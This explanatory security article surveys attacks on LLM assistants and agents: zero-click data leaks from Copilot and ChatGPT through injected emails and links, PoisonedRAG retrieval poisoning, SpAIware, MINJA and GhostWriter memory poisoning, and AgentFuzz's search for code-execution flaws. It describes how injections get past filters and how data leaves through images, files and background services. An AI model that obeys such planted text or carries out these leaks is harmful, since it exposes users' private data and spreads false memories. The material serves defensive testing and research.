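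Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both rated the attack as needing no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft treated the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component and included a small effect on data integrity.

Outsiders can't easily check the claim that nobody exploited EchoLeak, because the attack left no malicious program on the victim's computer and the request for the image went to a Microsoft domain. The ShadowLeak attack left even less evidence with the customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a Gmail account, search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's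 servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

Aim Labs' publications conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email.

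### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

A planted document does not have to steal anything. It can also make an application give a wrong answer, such as a false bank account number for paying a supplier. In both cases the document must meet two conditions. The application has to retrieve it, and its text then has to change the answer in the way the attacker wants. The chance of success is therefore

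P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

If the application retrieves the attacker's document for 80% of the relevant questions, and the document changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Testers should measure the two rates separately, because a change to the search can lower the retrieval rate while leaving the model just as easy to mislead.

Zou and colleagues carried out the founding experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They chose a set of questions and a wrong answer to each, then planted texts in a document store to make a RAG system give those answers. Each text had one part to get it retrieved and another to make the model give the wrong answer. When the attacker could not examine the search model, the first part was the question itself, which made the text's embedding similar to the question's. The second part was a passage, written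 by a language model, that supported the wrong answer.

The store for Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, contained 2,681,468 genuine texts. With five planted texts per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, while five earlier attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time. The planted texts for one question made up about one in 536,000 of the texts in the store. A store's size offers little protection because a planted text competes only with the few genuine texts closest to the question.

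The researchers found that paraphrasing the question and filtering texts by perplexity were insufficient defences. A reworded question keeps its meaning, so its embedding stays close to those of the planted texts. A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag fluent text written by another language model. An injection filter may also miss a planted text, because the text can be a plain false statement without instructions.

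The 97% figure depends on how many genuine texts are retrieved alongside the planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted texts retrieved outnumber those with the correct answer. If an application retrieves five chunks, five planted texts can fill every place. But if the attacker can plant only one, and three chunks of the real policy appear beside it, the model is more likely to give the correct answer. The same paper introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question, and compares it with four earlier attacks using three sets of questions. A company therefore cannot rely on genuine documents outnumbering planted ones for protection.

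The models Zou and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at detecting conflicts between sources. However, a model can't determine from the text alone which of two plausible account numbers is right. The surest defenses are to control who can add documents to the store and to take critical facts from a database that few people can edit.

### When the retriever has more access than the user

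According to Microsoft, Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the user who entered it, so EchoLeak could reach only data the victim was allowed to read. The attack did not depend on a permissions error. Other applications have a separate flaw, in which the retriever can read more than the user can.

This flaw arises easily because the glue code usually needs an account that can read every document to build the index. If the code also uses that account to answer questions, any employee can search the whole store. In the leave example, the nearest chunks might include a manager's private note about a colleague's sick leave. An ordinary question is enough to retrieve it, without planting a document or tricking the model. If the application also has EchoLeak's weaknesses, a stranger can steal data by email that the victim was never allowed to see.

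The repair belongs in the search code. The index stores a list of permitted users or groups with each chunk, and the search removes forbidden chunks before it ranks the rest. Removing them after ranking is less reliable, because if the five nearest chunks are all forbidden, the user gets no answer, even though the sixth might have been permitted and useful. The index also has to reflect changes in permissions. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends searching with different users' credentials. Testers should also withdraw a user's access to a document and immediately repeat the search.

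A company can have correct search code and still expose too much because its permissions are too generous. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* describes how old sharing settings, public links and large user groups leave confidential files open to employees who would never have found them on their own. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, said companies had relied on such files being tedious to find, but that an AI agent doesn't get tired. The assistant's own controls can also fail. Microsoft has acknowledged and fixed an error that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies against it.

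### New leaks from Copilot in 2026

Later attacks on Copilot informally retested Microsoft's repairs. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published an attack chain that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the address contained a search query that Copilot followed as instructions. The injection therefore arrived in the link rather than in a document, but the attack again used an image to leak data.

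Copilot's output filter neutralised the image only after the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, had already requested the image. The content security policy failed in much the same way as before. It allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the servers behind Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft fixed the flaws used in the attack. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of output before the browser displays it, and checking every permitted domain for services that fetch addresses supplied by users.

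In December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click leaks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. All three attacks began with an email that got past the injection filter. They differed in how the data left:

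- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot put the address in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that it had created. A Microsoft service that processes files in the background then visited the address.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server, despite the network restrictions on the environment where it ran.

The browser's content security policy cannot stop the file method, because that method uses a service that runs on Microsoft's servers. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the service's request could even happen after the chat had ended. The researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. The researchers knew of no affected customers.

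The injection itself had changed little since 2025. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that the email presented as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Cato concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the three repaired flaws support it. The flaws don't show how often the filter stops less careful attackers, and neither Cato nor Microsoft has published a success rate.

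### Filtering text or limiting the application

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the company's defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Filters and system prompt warnings are probabilistic, while limits that code enforces on data and actions can be deterministic.

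The difference between filtering emails and blocking outbound data matters most against an attacker who can send many emails. Suppose each differently worded email has a 5% chance of causing a leak, and a filter stops 90% of them at random. The chance per email falls to 0.5%, but if the attacker sends 200 such emails, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the application can't send any data to outside servers, the chance is zero however many emails arrive.

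In response to EchoLeak, Willison (2025) used the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, although a planted document can still cause a false answer if the application reads it.

Microsoft now lets administrators set a rule that stops Copilot from using email from external domains in its answers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it. The rule would also hide an EchoLeak email sent from an external domain, but an attacker might still get in another way, such as through a shared document.

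The rule stops the assistant from reading messages from customers or suppliers, which makes it much less useful to a sales team. It also applies to old emails, so the same question can get a different answer once the rule is on. A sister company with its own Microsoft 365 system counts as external. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives. Microsoft leaves it off by default, and as of July 2026 planned general release for January 2027.

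Filtering keeps more of that usefulness. In July 2026, Microsoft began previewing a filter that checks email for injections before it reaches the mailbox and quarantines suspicious messages as phishing. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter needs no setup for customers with the right licence, and Copilot can still use the email that passes. Like the XPIA classifier, the filter has difficulty with instructions worded as normal business. Filters can also reduce usefulness more than they appear to. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard roughly halved the share of tasks that an agent completed, and most of the adaptive attacks still succeeded.

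Blocking the ways data can leave usually disrupts work less than blocking outside email, because few employees need an assistant's answer to load images from unknown websites. Microsoft reports that it blocked this route after the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a leak through Markdown images, and that it looks for variants of every reported flaw. But EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all got around limits of this kind. Even a rule that a program always applies doesn't cover a link format or background service that its developers forgot. New features also add routes, as Copilot's ability to create files did. Limits are therefore more reliable than filters only if developers keep a complete list of the ways data can leave.

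Information-flow control is a broader approach that doesn't require judging each link or email. It attaches labels such as "private" and "untrusted" to data, and the labels carry over to anything produced from that data. Once an assistant has read a stranger's email and a confidential file, its answer has both labels, and the glue code refuses to send any part of that answer outside the company. Microsoft researchers have built a system of this type, FIDES, which the company describes as deterministic. The drawback is that this rule can also block legitimate work, such as a reply to a customer's email that uses figures from an internal spreadsheet.

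Applications can handle such cases by asking the user for approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft calls this very effective against leaks and unintended actions, though it acknowledges the inconvenience. Approval works best when requests are rare and the screen shows exactly what will be sent and where, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the browser loads images without asking the user.

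Testers can check filters and limits separately. To test the whole chain, they put a unique made-up phrase in a private file, then plant an email or document that tells the model to send the phrase to a server they control. They then ask ordinary questions from a test account and check whether the phrase reaches the server. They should repeat this many times and record how often the application retrieves the planted text, how often the model follows it and how often a request goes out. The server will also receive requests from the provider's own systems, which would not appear in the company's network logs.

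Testers can check the limits without using the model. They write answers by hand that contain every form of link and image the display accepts, then pass them, both whole and in small pieces, to the code that displays answers. They do the same with each type of file the assistant can create. Even one request to an outside server is a finding, and the testers can repeat the same test after the fix.

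## False memories planted in ChatGPT

EchoLeak could take data only when Copilot retrieved the attacker's email to answer a question, but an application with memory can carry an attacker's text into later conversations. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed an attack of this kind, which he called SpAIware. A web page or document made ChatGPT save a false memory, and the chatbot's macOS app then sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer, in that conversation and all later ones.

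### How memory works

A ChatGPT memory was originally a short note in plain text. When OpenAI announced the feature in February 2024, Willison (2024) called its design "delightfully simple". The system prompt describes a tool named "bio" that saves information. If a user asks ChatGPT to remember a trip in July, the model writes a request to the tool with the text to save. The surrounding software stores the text and displays "Memory updated". The model therefore decides when to save something, and any text in its context window can influence that decision.

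OpenAI stores the note separately from the conversation. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warned users that deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it. According to *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the glue code adds the saved notes to the end of the system prompt in each new chat. The model therefore reads them alongside OpenAI's own instructions, before the user's first message.

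In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that builds memories from past chats, so ChatGPT no longer relies only on explicit notes. Willison concluded from Rehberger's investigation that the app puts a summary of those chats in the system prompt rather than searching them. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* a memory system built on a stronger version of this process. It remembers things without being asked and updates memories over time, for example after a planned trip ends. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, so ChatGPT may form memories from text written by other people.

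Other agents keep memories in a database and retrieve only those most similar to the current task, as RAG does with documents. Some save each question with the steps they took to answer it and use the record as a worked example for similar questions.

### From the first report to a partial fix

SpAIware leaked data through a flaw that predated ChatGPT's memory feature. In April 2023, Rehberger told OpenAI that an injected instruction could make ChatGPT put a user's data in an image address, the method EchoLeak later used on Copilot. In December 2023, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran on the user's device, and at first only the web version had it, so the iOS app remained vulnerable. The macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same flaw.

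In May 2024, Rehberger reported that untrusted content could also make ChatGPT save memories. He planted them through a Google document, in which every bullet point became a memory, and through an uploaded image. A web page failed at first because ChatGPT read the page but did not call the memory tool. Rehberger got around this a few times, either by having the page request a picture before the memory or by delaying the memory request until the user's next messages. He concluded that OpenAI had only made the model more resistant, since code that blocked the tool after browsing would have stopped both tricks. He could plant dozens of memories at once or delete all the existing ones.

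OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's stored data. In security, integrity means that only authorised people can change data. Someone who writes a document has no authority to change a reader's stored data, so by this standard Rehberger was right.

In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two flaws. The planted memory contained instructions to load an invisible image whose address included the user's latest message, and ChatGPT followed them in every new chat. In September, OpenAI released a fix in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on the 20th.

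The fix restricted only how data could leave ChatGPT. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* states that the address check still let some information through, and that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store any memory. An attacker could therefore keep planting false facts, such as a fraudulent support number.

### Why one success counts many times

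Suppose a malicious page successfully attacks 2% of the people who ask an assistant to read it. If 1,000 people do, the attack affects 20 conversations. If each success also plants a memory, and each of those 20 people has 100 more conversations before finding the memory, the attack can affect up to 2,000 more conversations without another injection.

A false memory that rarely changes an answer is still likely to do so over many conversations. If it changes the answer in 5% of conversations, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

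Intruders in conventional systems also try to keep their access, for example by creating a hidden account or installing a program that starts whenever the computer does. Defenders can search for such accounts and programs. A poisoned memory persists without a malicious process running, as David Kasabji of the security company Conscia points out in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). Reinstalling the app doesn't remove the memory, because it belongs to the user's account.

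A false memory is more limited than a hidden account. Through it, an attacker can use only the data and tools the assistant has, and a user who finds the note can read and delete it. The difference is smaller if the attacker can send new instructions, as intruders do through a command-and-control server. Rehberger noted that his attack made sending them technically possible.

### MINJA and shared memory

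SpAIware required the victim to open the attacker's content. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory.

One target was a medical agent that answers questions about patient records and saves its reasoning. The attacker wants it to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false note that A's data is now under B's number. The agent accepts this, looks up B and saves the whole exchange. The attacker then asks more questions about A, shortening the note each time. The agent retrieves the earlier exchanges as examples and copies their reasoning, so it keeps looking up B.

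By the end, the note is gone, and the memory contains ordinary questions about A paired with false reasoning. When a clinician asks about A, the agent retrieves these records because the questions are similar. The shared store failed as a control because it accepted one user's records as trusted examples for everyone else.

Dong and colleagues also tested a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In each experiment, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones that did not concern the victim. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false reasoning the attacker wanted to store. The agents then used this reasoning for 76.8% of new questions about the victim. The rate ranged from 57% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. Accuracy on unrelated tasks fell by ten percentage points for the question-answering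 agent and by less than two for the others.

These results depend on users sharing one memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to take over the victim's account first. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but OpenAI describes the setting as permission to use chats and memories to improve its models. That does not place one user's memories in another user's chats. MINJA is therefore more relevant to a hospital or company agent whose users share a memory than to a personal chatbot.

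The medical and question-answering agents also saved every exchange, because their users could not easily tell whether an answer was right. An agent that saved only verified answers would be harder to poison.

### Retests under more realistic conditions

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical agent that already had legitimate memories (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, January 2026). They stored six records, two of them about the victim patient, and varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question. The table gives the attack success rates.

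| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent mostly retrieved legitimate records about the patient when it could retrieve only three, but it also retrieved the poisoned ones when it could retrieve ten. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to poison.

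The number of records alone gives less protection than the retest suggests. A poisoned record competes only with the records most similar to the question, like a planted text in PoisonedRAG. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient numbers, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% on shopping. None of those queries concerned the victim. A patient with many correct records is therefore probably much safer than a new patient with none. The retest also used only one pair of patients and two to four attack queries. Its agent compared questions letter by letter, while most agents in the original study used embeddings.

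*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) raises a different objection to MINJA, which is that outsiders usually can't query a company's agent. They can email its users, however. In the paper's GhostWriter attack, an email or calendar invitation contains a false fact, such as a colleague's new email address, and the agent saves it while processing the inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

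Torres and colleagues ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent already had memories from a simulated working week. The agents stored the false information about 98% of the time, and retrieved memories changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. The storage rate was high because most of the systems save nearly everything they receive. The two that rewrite text before saving it sometimes lost the attacker's message. The researchers had adapted all five systems into office assistants with simulated email, so the figures may not apply to commercial products.

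### Attempts on deployed assistants

Companies have already tried to plant memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, and most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company. Free software for making such buttons was available.

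Microsoft compares the practice to adware because it repeatedly promotes a brand without the user's informed consent. The count covers attempts and does not show how many assistants stored the text. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported cases in Copilot. Apart from such promotion, attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely in November 2026, and most known cases came from security researchers, according to IT Pro.

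Researchers also found ways around OpenAI's later protections. ChatGPT browsed the web through a second model that had no access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes how a comment on a web page could make the second model pass instructions to ChatGPT, which then saved or leaked memories. Tenable reported this in December 2024 and had received no fix by its last update in March 2025.

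OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connected app such as Gmail. It also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use Gmail. A shared file planted a memory telling ChatGPT to open a particular email from the attacker before every answer and follow the instructions in it. The attacker could then change the instructions by sending a new email. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

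Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* reported that Rehberger had planted lasting memories in Google's chatbot. Researchers at Cisco compromised the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an attack called MemoryTrap. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, where the model had given them too much authority.

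### A memory test in steps

Testers need their own accounts and a harmless false fact that could not come from anywhere else, such as the name of an invented taxi firm.

1. Write. The tester puts the fact in a document, a web page, an email and a pre-filled link, then gives the assistant an ordinary task involving each one. The tester records how often the assistant saves the fact and whether it notifies the user.

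2. End the session. The tester closes the chat and, if the application builds memories in the background, waits for that process to run.

3. Start a new session without the original content. A second chat with memory switched off serves as a comparison. In ChatGPT, this can be a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized". If the invented firm appears there too, it did not come from memory.

4. Observe several sessions. The tester asks for a taxi, then tries related and unrelated tasks. One check is not enough, because some poisoned memories have no effect until a particular request arrives. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (2026) describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks, in which some attacks passed checks of individual steps and became apparent only in later interactions.

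5. Delete the memory. In ChatGPT, the same fact may be in a saved memory, the memory summary, an old chat, a file and a connected app, and OpenAI tells users to remove it from each. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

6. Check that the deletion worked. An empty list is weak evidence, since ChatGPT's memory summary does not show everything the app may use. The tester repeats the questions from step 4, immediately and again some days later, because deletion takes time and a background process might rebuild the memory from a source the tester missed. If the fact appeared in 60% of sessions before deletion, five sessions without it would happen by chance only 1% of the time. If it appeared in 5%, the tester needs about 90 such sessions to reach the same 1%. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, which the tester cannot inspect.

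7. Check separation between users. The tester plants a new fact from one account and asks related questions from another, including one in the same company workspace. For an agent with shared memory, the tester also tries a series of queries like MINJA's. If the agent passes work to other agents, those need the same check. Cisco's Idan Habler explained in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a single poisoned memory could spread between sessions, users and subagents.

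The report should give separate rates for saving the fact, retrieving it and acting on it, because each has a different repair.

### Confirmation, source labels and expiry

Rehberger recommended that applications stop calling tools automatically once untrusted text enters a conversation, or at least let the user decide first. A confirmation screen would probably have exposed his demonstration, in which ChatGPT recorded that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. It would work less well against a plausible false memory, such as a colleague's new address, or if requests for approval were frequent. Forcepoint, a security company, suggests holding a memory for confirmation when it contradicts an existing one, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Confirmation also works better for individual notes than for a summary that a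 background process continually rewrites, because the summary has no single entry for the user to approve.

Source labels record where each memory came from, so that the application can treat a stranger's email differently from a user's request. Torres and colleagues built a defence on this idea. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four properties, and code calculates:

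usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves a memory only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction has a type score of 1, so an instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the agent rejects it. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so its vulnerability in the same email is 0.08. If the model rates the contact as essential, usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the agent saves it. The formula could therefore let through the false email address that the researchers use as their main example. Their strictest setting also rejects anything scored as likely to change the agent's behaviour, and a second check screens memories at retrieval. They report that the defence greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

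Labels are more reliable if code assigns them based on the actual source. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model help judge how trustworthy each memory was. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, including 54 attacks, and gave every one a perfect score. Code can also mislabel the text behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which arrives as the user's own message, so the application has to label pre-filled text as coming from the website.

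Filters that read the text of queries or memories have the same weakness as other guardrails. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly what to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on patient numbers but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. When they gave it a general warning, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on patient numbers. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents an attack that spreads the harm over several memories, each harmless by itself, so a filter that checks them one at a time can miss it.

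Expiry limits how long a false memory can affect a user's conversations. If a user has five conversations a day and unconfirmed memories expire after 30 days, a planted memory can affect at most about 150 conversations. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry does not stop an attacker who poisons a shared memory just before the victim uses it. Expiry also removes useful facts, such as an allergy, unless the user confirms them. It is sensible to let unconfirmed memories from outside sources expire quickly and to keep those the user has approved.

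None of these measures guarantees that every stored memory is true, so the application should also limit what a memory can make the assistant do. David C's rule of thumb on privileges applies equally to a stranger's email and to a memory taken from it. But the glue code can enforce the rule only if it saved the source label with the memory.

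## AgentFuzz and model output that runs as code

Model output can do immediate damage if the glue code runs it as a program or inserts it into a database query. An attacker who controls that output may be able to read files on the server or take it over. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented AgentFuzz, a tool that searches for such flaws automatically, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. They ran it on 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 23 of which have received CVEs.

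### A calculator that runs any code

Language models can make mistakes in arithmetic, so a developer may have the model turn a question into a calculation and let ordinary software work out the answer. In simplified form, the glue code looks like this:

```
question   = message from the user
expression = model("Write this as one line of arithmetic: " + question)
result     = evaluate_as_code(expression)
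show result
```

If a user asks for 12% of 340, the model writes `0.12 * 340` and the evaluator returns 40.8. But a general evaluator, such as Python's `eval` function, accepts far more than arithmetic. If the user gets the model to write code that lists the server's files, the evaluator runs that too. Security professionals call this remote code execution (RCE). *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which code written by a maths application's model could encrypt a connected database.

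The flaw is in the glue code, which trusts text that the user can influence. Telling the model to write only arithmetic makes an attack harder, but the evaluator will still run whatever it receives.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM applications, had this flaw in its maths feature. Versions up to 0.0.131 let a prompt injection run code through Python's `exec` function, according to *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The vulnerability database Safety lists version 0.0.142 as containing the fix.

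The maths feature also used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, which had a similar flaw. The security company Miggo explains that numexpr passed unchecked input to `eval`, so a crafted expression could still run code. The GitHub advisory *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023) lists numexpr 2.8.5 and LangChain 0.0.308 as the fixed versions. The numexpr fix rejects expressions containing certain dangerous characters.

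A restricted parser is safer because it lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden:

```
tree = parse(expression)      # finds the structure but runs nothing
for each part of tree:
    if part is not a number, a bracket, +, -, * or /:
        reject
result = calculate(tree)      # can only add, subtract, multiply and divide
```

Even an attacker with complete control of the model's output can now get only a number or an error. The developer should also limit the length of the expression and the size of the numbers, because a huge calculation could use up the server's memory or time. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) searched 20 agents for ways to exhaust their resources and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them.

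Database queries need a similar repair. Suppose a shop's assistant has the model write an SQL command to answer each question about orders. Parameterised queries do not help here, because they protect the values in a command and the model is writing the command itself. The developer can instead write the queries in advance and let the model choose one:

```
name, month = model("Choose a query and a month for: " + question)
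if name is not in approved_queries:
    reject
rows = run(approved_queries[name], customer = login_id, month = month)
```

The customer number comes from the login, so the model cannot request someone else's orders. The month goes to the database as a parameter. If users need to ask questions the developer did not anticipate, the glue code can parse the model's query and accept only commands that read from listed tables. The database account should also be able to read only those tables, in case the parser misses something.

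### Taint analysis and fuzzing

Taint analysis traces untrusted text through a program. The text enters at a source, such as a chat box, and the analysis marks it as tainted. Anything the program produces from tainted text is tainted too. A sink is an operation, such as running code or querying a database, that can do harm if it receives the wrong input. The program is vulnerable if tainted text can reach a sink without an adequate check. In the calculator, the user's message is the source and the evaluator is the sink. The model's output counts as tainted because an attacker can influence it through the message.

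Analysts can look for such paths with static analysis, which examines code without running it. It is quick, but it can report paths that no real input can follow. It can also miss real paths. An agent often looks up a tool by the name the model supplies, so the code contains no fixed link from the chat box to the tool.

Fuzzing takes the opposite approach and runs the program on many generated inputs to see what goes wrong. A fuzzer starts with a few example inputs, called seeds, and repeatedly makes small changes to them. A directed greybox fuzzer tries to reach a particular place in the code and monitors part of the program's internal activity to see which inputs get closer. Conventional fuzzers change inputs at random, for example by flipping single bits. This works well for image files, but random changes to a sentence mostly produce spelling mistakes, and an agent will use a different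 tool only if the meaning of the request changes.

### LLMSmith and the early LangChain CVEs

The first systematic search for these flaws used static analysis. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, a tool that traces paths from functions that run code back to the functions that application developers call. It found 51 such paths in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities, which led to 13 CVEs.

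Most had the same cause as the calculator flaw. In LangChain, CVE-2023-39659 covered three features that answer questions about tables by running code from the model, and CVE-2023-36095 covered another feature that ran such code without checking it. CVE-2023-34541, which others had discovered first, differed slightly because LangChain used `eval` while loading a prompt from a file.

The researchers then tested 51 applications that might contain such flaws. They had to find out whether each one ran code, because a model can invent plausible output for a program that never ran. They asked for results that a model is unlikely to get right without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fingerprint computed from the text). If the application passed, they tried a harmless system command and then checked whether the server could connect to the internet. They successfully attacked 17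 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. In 14, an attacker could have taken full control of the server.

Some frameworks ran the model's code in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code can reach. PandasAI, a framework for analysing data, restricted which words and functions the code could use, but the researchers got around these restrictions using features of Python. Auto-GPT ran the code in a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The two paths that LLMSmith found in Auto-GPT did not lead to a vulnerability.

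### How AgentFuzz searches

AgentFuzz combines static analysis with fuzzing and uses a language model to write and revise the inputs. It works in seven steps:

1. Find the sinks. AgentFuzz searches the agent's source code for functions that run code, run system commands, fetch web addresses, fill in templates or query databases. The 20 agents contained 828 calls to such functions.

2. Trace the calls backwards. From each sink, AgentFuzz works back through the functions that lead to it and records their names. For the calculator, the path might be `calculator → eval`.

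3. Write starting prompts. A language model infers from these names what the component does, then writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use it, such as a request to calculate 3 × (4 + 5). Developers usually give components descriptive names so that the agent's own model can choose between them.

4. Run the agent. AgentFuzz sends it the prompt and records which functions it uses.

5. Score the prompt. A high score means that the prompt came close to making the agent use the vulnerable component.

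6. Revise a high-scoring prompt. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the language model rewrites the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the path, a program called a constraint solver works out what value would satisfy the condition. AgentFuzz then changes the matching part of the prompt. One agent's search tool, for example, ran text as code only if the text contained a particular label, and the solver could determine the label from the code.

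7. Confirm the flaw. Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test instruction, such as one that prints the number 1. Monitoring code at the sink checks whether the instruction arrives.

With the researchers' settings, the score in step 5 is

score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1/x) − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target component. The distance x is the number of steps in the code from the sink to the nearest function that ran. If static analysis finds no link between them, x is treated as infinite, so 1/x is zero. The penalty P is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already chosen the prompt, plus 0.1 for each time it has chosen the path, so the search does not keep returning to the same prompts and paths.

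Suppose two prompts both use tools with no known link to the sink, so distance does not distinguish them. The first uses a document search similar to the target and gets a rating of 8, while the second uses a web search and gets 2. Their scores are 4 and 1, so AgentFuzz revises the first. If it has already chosen that prompt and path ten times, the penalty of 3 lowers the score to 1, and the second prompt can be chosen.

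The researchers tested how much each part contributed by removing or replacing it. AgentFuzz found 27 of the 34 vulnerabilities without the meaning rating, 26 when it chose prompts at random and 25 when it could not revise them. It found only 19 when it started from generic attack prompts, so writing a suitable first request contributed most.

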